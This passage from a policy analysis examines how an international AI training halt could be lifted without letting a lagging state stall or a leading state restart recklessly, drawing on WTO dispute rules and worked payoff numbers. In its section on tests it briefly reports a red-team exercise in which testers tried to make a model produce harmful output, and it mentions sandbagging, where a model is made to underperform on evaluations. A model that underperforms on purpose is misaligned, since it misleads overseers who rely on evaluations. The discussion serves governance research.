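Penalties for leaving a halt keep a reckless leader inside, but they also strengthen a laggard that is stalling. The rules for restarting can be more selective because they affect what each side gains by refusing to agree to a restart. They can reduce what a laggard gains by waiting, narrow the grounds for objecting, change what happens when there is no agreement, raise the number of objectors needed, or compensate the laggard on terms it can't improve by refusing. Each rule has to guard against both a laggard that wants delay for its own advantage and a leader that wants to restart before the safety work is done.

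### Holding the gap still

In the worked example, the laggard gains 0.06 a month by refusing because it closes half a month of the gap each month. If matching limits on both sides kept the gap constant, it would instead lose 0.04 a month by refusing. It might still refuse for a while in the hope of payment, but it would have no reason to delay just to gain time.

Matching limits would also cut the leader's loss from waiting from 0.16 a month to 0.06, so it would be less tempted to declare the safety work finished early. With an exit cost of 1.0, it would accept a delay of more than sixteen months, whereas without matching limits it would leave at once if it faced a delay of a year.

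An equal FLOP limit alone would not preserve the gap between leader and laggard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year as algorithms improved. A laggard whose largest run used a tenth of the leader's FLOP could therefore match the leader's models in about two years without a larger run, if its researchers kept working and the leader's stopped. Matching limits would have to cover research into algorithms too. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify this because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The limits should also stop each side's stock of chips from growing. Otherwise the time a cheating laggard needs to catch up would keep shrinking, as it does in Gan's model.

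A laggard might refuse to join on these terms, as Pakistan has refused a freeze on fissile material. Negotiators could instead offer to let it catch up slowly. In the worked example, a laggard that closed 0.1 months of the gap each month would gain 0.02 a month from catching up and lose 0.04 by waiting, so it would still prefer an early restart. Over a year its gap would shrink from 6 months to 4.8. That might be too little to persuade the laggard to join, and more than the leader wanted to give.

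Another option is to freeze only the state that objects to a restart. The laggard could train up to the cap during the halt, but once the parties' tests showed that a restart was safe, any state that objected would have to stop training while its objection lasted. This would turn the six-month joint freeze, which a leader might propose to find out whether a laggard's doubts were sincere, into a standing rule. A sincere laggard would lose 0.04 a month while it objected, and one that objected only to buy time would gain nothing. The laggard would still have a reason to slow the safety work itself, since it could catch up until the tests were passed.

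### Writing the tests in advance

If the parties agreed at the start on what evidence would be enough to raise the limit, a state that is behind would find it harder to move from one objection to another, as opponents of whaling did after scientists had worked out safe catch limits. The tests would help most if both sides read the results the same way, but Finke notes that such tests usually track the risk less accurately.

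If resumption required a record free of serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose, Finke warns. Finke still grades this criterion high for verifiability and medium for accuracy. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. The parties would have to count only the worst ones, and then argue about which were bad enough and whether the AI system or its user was to blame. A state ahead in AI that wanted to resume soon would be tempted to hide incidents or blame them on users. A period without serious incidents under the limits is also weak evidence about what would happen without them.

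Finke also considers a council of experts. The parties could ask it to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over, say, 25 years if development resumed. That question covers every risk, but a government that weighed the risks differently or was more cautious than the council could easily reject the answer. Finke expects governments to see such a council as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a fixed list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would leave less to opinion, but the value of the council's verdict would depend on how well the list was chosen.

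Governments could write the list of criteria themselves and leave the council to judge whether they have been met. If any change to the list needed everyone's consent, the laggard could not make it stricter when the leader was close to passing, and the leader could not make it easier. A consensus rule would do less harm for these changes, because the default would be the standard both had already accepted. But it would also make mistakes in the list hard to correct. By comparison, *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that proposals for FLOP thresholds call for revisions every year or even every couple of months, because algorithms improve so fast.

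### How close are researchers to a usable test?

No existing test could justify a restart on its own. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would lift a halt only once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They think that this would probably take years or decades, and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence. Both work at MIRI, which favours a long halt, but Finke, who recommends a five-year agreement, also calls the question open.

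Finke describes several lines of research that a test could build on. In the most ambitious, researchers would extract the algorithm that a trained model has learned, then prove mathematically that it meets written safety requirements. The parties could require such proofs for a class of AI systems useful enough to deliver much of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. A valid proof would leave little to dispute, but many people in AI development consider such proofs out of reach.

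A second approach is to pay people to attack a model and count their successes. In one 2025 experiment that Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output. They succeeded on many of the ten tasks, but no one completed them all. When the developers opened the model to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. The result depended on how many people attacked the model and for how long. A leading state would therefore want a short test with few attackers, while a lagging state would want one with no end date. Such tests also measure how well a model resists misuse, and provide little evidence about whether it would act against its makers' wishes.

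Some researchers hope to address that second danger by listing all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses internally and explaining its output in terms of them. They have not agreed on how to turn this into a pass mark. Finke does not recommend any particular one of these tests, and says none would be enough by itself.

Tests of what a model can do are more developed. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Luca Righetti argues that their results are easier to interpret when a model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about making a biological weapon probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that answers them well might still give little practical help. However, small changes in a question's wording can change the score, and nobody can think of every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not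 yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

These limits matter more for restarting training than for releasing a finished product, because a restart leads to models that don't exist yet, and the poor performance of today's models is weak evidence of how the next ones will perform. A developer that wanted to restart could also make its model do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Scher point out that researchers don't know how to establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

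Whoever judges the evidence needs access to it. After Plan A came out in July 2026, a staff member at METR, which assesses AI companies' models for dangerous risks, described its latest investigation on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and had to explain in advance how each one related to the risk of losing control of AI. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, the companies could redact whatever they chose, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material.

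The METR writer thinks that opening all AI research to outsiders, as Plan A proposes, would make it much easier to agree on which practices are dangerous. But the United States would also lose a large part of its lead over China. The evidence that would best answer a laggard's doubts would therefore help it catch up, and it might demand the evidence for that reason. If only a neutral body saw the research, less would leak, but the laggard would have to trust the body's findings.

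With evidence this weak, much depends on who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". A laggard could block a restart almost indefinitely if the leader had to prove it was safe, whereas the leader could restart almost at will if the objector had to prove danger. Existing tests could settle the clearest cases, for instance by ruling out a restart while outsiders can still break a model's safeguards in days. They can't show that a restart is safe, so someone will have to make that judgement and the voting rule will still matter.

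### Limits that rise unless members stop them

If a halt expires unless states agree to renew it, the leading state can end it by blocking renewal. A World Trade Organization (WTO) moratorium lapsed this way in March 2026. Since 1998, members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streaming. The United States and the European Union wanted to make the moratorium permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. Because the WTO decides by consensus, the moratorium ended when ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed on a permanent ban among themselves. A similar group could not rescue an AI halt, because a halt without the leader would be worth little.

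The WTO's rules on trade disputes use a different default, which a halt could copy. When one member accuses another of breaking the trade rules, a panel investigates and writes a report. Within 60 days the members adopt the report unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Adoption is almost automatic because the winning country would have to agree to the rejection. Lawyers call this reverse or negative consensus. Under the system that the WTO replaced, the losing country could block the report.

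The limit would rise 60 days after the technical body reported that the tests for the next step had been passed, unless all members agreed to block the increase. A state that is behind could then neither gain time by refusing nor demand concessions for its consent. But this rule, full reverse consensus, would not protect against a rash restart, because the leader could push the limit up over every other member's objection by refusing to block it.

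The WTO also shows that a government unable to block decisions may instead block the appointment of the people who make them. A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members hear each case. Governments adopt its reports by reverse consensus too, so no single government can block them. But they appoint its members by ordinary consensus, to four-year terms. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and the body became unable to hear cases as the old terms ran out. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the end of binding two-stage dispute settlement to 11 December 2019. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

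A country that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear the case, because members may not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The Mail & Guardian reported 25 of these "appeals into the void", four of them in the past year. The losing side has in effect regained the veto that reverse consensus took away. Many countries choose not to use it, but the system now depends on their restraint.

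The United States had reasons for its refusal. It accused the Appellate Body of overstepping its mandate, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In April 2026 it told other members that its "fundamental concerns with WTO dispute settlement have not been addressed", according to *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). In an earlier report, USTR complained that the judges repeatedly missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Whether or not these complaints were justified, a single government disabled the body by refusing to fill its vacancies, and that government was not trying to catch up with anyone.

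WTO panels have kept working because their rules let the director-general choose the panelists when the two sides can't agree. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

A halt's technical body would need the same protection, because a laggard that couldn't vote against an increase could refuse to appoint the experts who certify it. Experts could stay in office until someone replaced them, and a neutral official could fill any seat that stayed empty for a month. Another model is the interim appeal scheme that some WTO members set up in 2020, which picks arbitrators at random from a standing pool of ten. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reported that the scheme had 62 members by September 2026,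 covering 60.4% of world trade. The members include China and the European Union but not the United States.

No appointment rule removes the problem entirely, because the agreement must still specify what happens if the body produces no report. A laggard would gain by blocking the report if the limit then stayed in place, and the leader would gain by blocking it if the limit then rose.

### How many objectors, and on what grounds

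Consensus and reverse consensus differ in how many states must object to stop an increase. With Finke's 33 signatories, stopping one takes a single objection under consensus, nine under the whaling commission's three-quarters rule, seventeen under a simple majority and all 33 under reverse consensus. Negotiators could pick any number between one and 33.

One proposal would require the consent of the leading states and a majority of the rest, so a restart would need the United States, China and 16 of the other 31 states. Smaller states could no longer demand payment one at a time, but China, the state most likely to be behind, would keep its veto. To weaken that veto, the rules could let China block an increase only if, say, a third of the other states joined it. China would then have to persuade eleven governments to block an increase for strategic reasons.

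But in Finke's scenario the other 31 are all NATO members, and so US allies. China could expect to lose any vote Washington cared about, and would probably refuse to sign. If negotiators invited more African, Asian and Latin American states, Washington might fear being outvoted instead. Both governments would also have reason to buy support.

Critics of Plan A raised the same difficulty. In the scenario, governments learn about one another's AI research and ban a training practice everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. At one point, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that this is a contest of strength,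 and that any procedure acceptable to one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present one, and invited the critic to suggest something better.

The parties could also require objectors to give reasons. WTO members who object to a panel report must explain why in writing at least ten days before the meeting on it. In a halt, an objector could be required to name the test it thinks has not been passed and the evidence that would change its mind. A sincere government could do this easily, and the other parties would have something to check. It would not stop a lagging state that was determined to prolong the halt. The United States has explained its objections to the Appellate Body at length and has still blocked appointments for more than six years. Written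 reasons are more useful if an objection lapses when the technical body finds that it has been answered.

### Paying on a timetable

Fixing a lagging state's benefits when the halt begins removes its incentive to haggle, but it can still gain by delaying while it catches up. Paying the benefits as each stage of resumption is reached could reduce that gain, because refusing to proceed would postpone the money.

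Monthly payments that end on a fixed date would discourage delay better than a single payment at the restart. Suppose that once the technical body certifies that the tests have been passed, the leader must pay the laggard 0.07 for each month training is allowed during the next twelve months. Each month of refusal then costs the laggard 0.07 and gains it 0.06, so it does slightly better by agreeing at once. The leader pays 0.84 in all and avoids a loss of 1.92. A single payment would do little because the laggard would still receive it after delaying. If the laggard were due 1.00 and valued money a year later at about 10% less, a year's delay would cost it around 0.09, far less than the 0.72 it would gain.

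The payment would also reward a government for ignoring real doubts. In this example, the laggard is 0.12 better off if it consents at once than if it refuses for a year. A laggard that valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 units would still refuse if it believed the restart added more than 0.12 percentage points of risk. A poor state that was offered a large sum and gave less thought to catastrophe might consent anyway. The damage would be smaller if payments began only after an independent body had certified the tests, or if the leader paid with something it could later stop, such as revenue or access to models, instead of weights.

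Barnett and Scher treat benefit sharing during a halt as an open question, and ask what recourse the other parties would have if a state that controlled AI development broke its promise. The leader could put the first year's payments in an escrow account at a neutral bank, so that the laggard would not have to trust the leader to make them. If the leader missed later payments, the laggard could do little except object to the next step.

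### When the objector is right

Any rule that overrides a state stalling to catch up also overrides a state that has found a real danger. The state that is behind may even be the better judge of the danger, since it has less to gain from a restart and its companies are not pressing for one. If it were the only state to object, a rule that required ten other states to join it would let the restart go ahead. If a vote wrongly delayed a restart, states could vote again in six months, but a wrong restart might kill everyone.

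Invented numbers can illustrate this. In the worked example, the two states together lose 0.10 for each month they wait, or 1.20 a year. Suppose they would together lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a justified objection would avert a 10% chance of one, provided that researchers used the year to fix the problem. Honouring a justified objection would then be worth 10. Letting every objector delay the restart by a year would be worthwhile if more than 12% of objections, or about one in eight, were justified. With a five-year delay, the states would lose 6.00, so more than 60% of objections would have to be justified.

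The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If the danger were only 1%, even a justified objection would do more harm than good once the delay passed ten months. If a catastrophe meant human extinction and the parties counted that as a loss of 10,000 units, they should accept a year's delay even if only one objection in 800 was justified. A government that fears extinction will therefore want to keep the consensus rule even if a laggard uses it to prolong the halt, while one that doubts the danger will see little point in the rule.

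Still, based on these numbers, it seems better to give a lone objector a short delay and require more support to extend it. A single state could hold up an increase for six months. Extending the delay by another six months might require the support of a third of the members or the agreement of the technical body, and anything longer might require a majority. Under a cap that let it catch up, a strategic laggard would gain at most 0.36 from the first six months. If it also had to stop its own training while it objected, it would lose 0.24. A sincere objector would have time to make its case, but would eventually be overruled if nobody agreed with it.

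Raising the FLOP limit in small steps makes both kinds of mistake less harmful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tripling the limit adds about as much capability as a year of better algorithms. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take seven such steps, and the parties could study the new models after each one before deciding whether to continue. They would also learn whether the tests had correctly predicted the new models' behavior, which they couldn't learn during the halt. But a state that was behind could gain three and a half years by delaying each step by six months. The rules could allow each state only a couple of such delays, but a state with sincere doubts would then have to guess which step was dangerous.

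A step towards resumption is reversible only if governments can still halt training. *The Closing Window* (2026) defines this option as the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if major governments came to believe that the risks were unacceptable. Barnett and Scher call the necessary laws, institutions and technical controls an "Off Switch", and want governments to build it whether or not they ever agree to a halt. The parties would therefore have to keep inspectors in data centres and continue tracking chips after training resumed.

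Even then, a new ban on training would not stop developers from running a dangerous model they had trained since the restart, so the parties would also need to control how chips run models. *The Closing Window* suggests either detecting forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or checking that chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive than controls on training. They would not cover a model whose weights had leaked or been put online, so the parties might agree to keep each new model's weights in secured data centres until the next review.

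The old compute limit might also be too high by the time states wanted to re-impose it. If training resumed for two years and algorithms improved ninefold, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the resumption. The right to re-impose limits would therefore have to include the right to lower them, which the leader would find hard to accept in advance.

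This right could also restore the laggard's veto, because a state that could reimpose the halt at will could wait for training to restart and then stop it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent that by having emergency limits lapse after thirty days, but a longer period, such as six months, would give a real danger time to become clear. If both sides had to stop all capability work during that period, the laggard would lose by reimposing the halt in bad faith.

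Resuming too late is usually a less serious mistake than resuming too early, but not always, because delay also does irreversible harm. People would die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Treaties also decay, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that it would be better to build superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that someone builds superintelligence in secret against the risk of ending the agreement. If a halt collapsed because one state had vetoed every attempt to loosen it, the result might be the unplanned restart that the veto was supposed to prevent.

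The remedies work better together than alone. Matching limits remove most of the reason to stall, so the parties can more safely consider objections. Letting any state delay resumption briefly, and for longer if it wins support, protects a sincere objector without letting it decide the outcome. Resuming in small steps, with the ability to stop at any time, makes it less dangerous to override an objection that turns out to be right. But the arrangement depends on tests that researchers have not yet developed and on a lagging state's willingness to accept limits that keep it behind.

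| Remedy | Effect on a laggard that wants delay | Effect on a leader that wants to restart too soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching limits that hold the gap fixed | Loses 0.04 a month by waiting, instead of gaining 0.06 | Loses 0.06 a month by waiting instead of 0.16, so it is less impatient | The laggard may refuse to join, and research is hard to inspect |
| A freeze on any state that objects | Can't catch up while it objects | Has to answer the objection during the freeze | The laggard may slow down the safety work instead |
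| Tests written in advance and judged by experts | Has less room to invent new conditions | Can't declare the work finished by itself | No existing test can show that a restart is safe |
| No serious incidents | Could cause incidents on purpose | Could hide incidents or blame users | A quiet halt says little about a restart |
| Increases that take effect unless members stop them | Can't block alone, but may try to disable the technical body | Gains power, and under full reverse consensus nobody can stop it | The agreement must say what happens if the body fails to report |
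| Leading states plus a majority of the rest | Keeps its veto if it counts as a leading state | Needs the other leading state and wider support | Allies vote together, and both sides may buy votes |
| Written reasons for objections | Has to name a test and the evidence it wants | Gets a specific objection to answer | A determined objector can keep giving reasons |
| Monthly payments that end on a fixed date | Loses slightly more than it gains by refusing | Pays 0.84 to avoid a loss of 1.92 | Rewards states for ignoring real doubts |
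| A short delay for one state, longer with support | Gains a few months at most | Has to wait while others examine the objection | Overrides a state that is right but alone |
| Small steps and a right to re-impose limits | Gets more chances to object | Can't jump straight to much larger runs | Limits can't undo models that developers have already trained |
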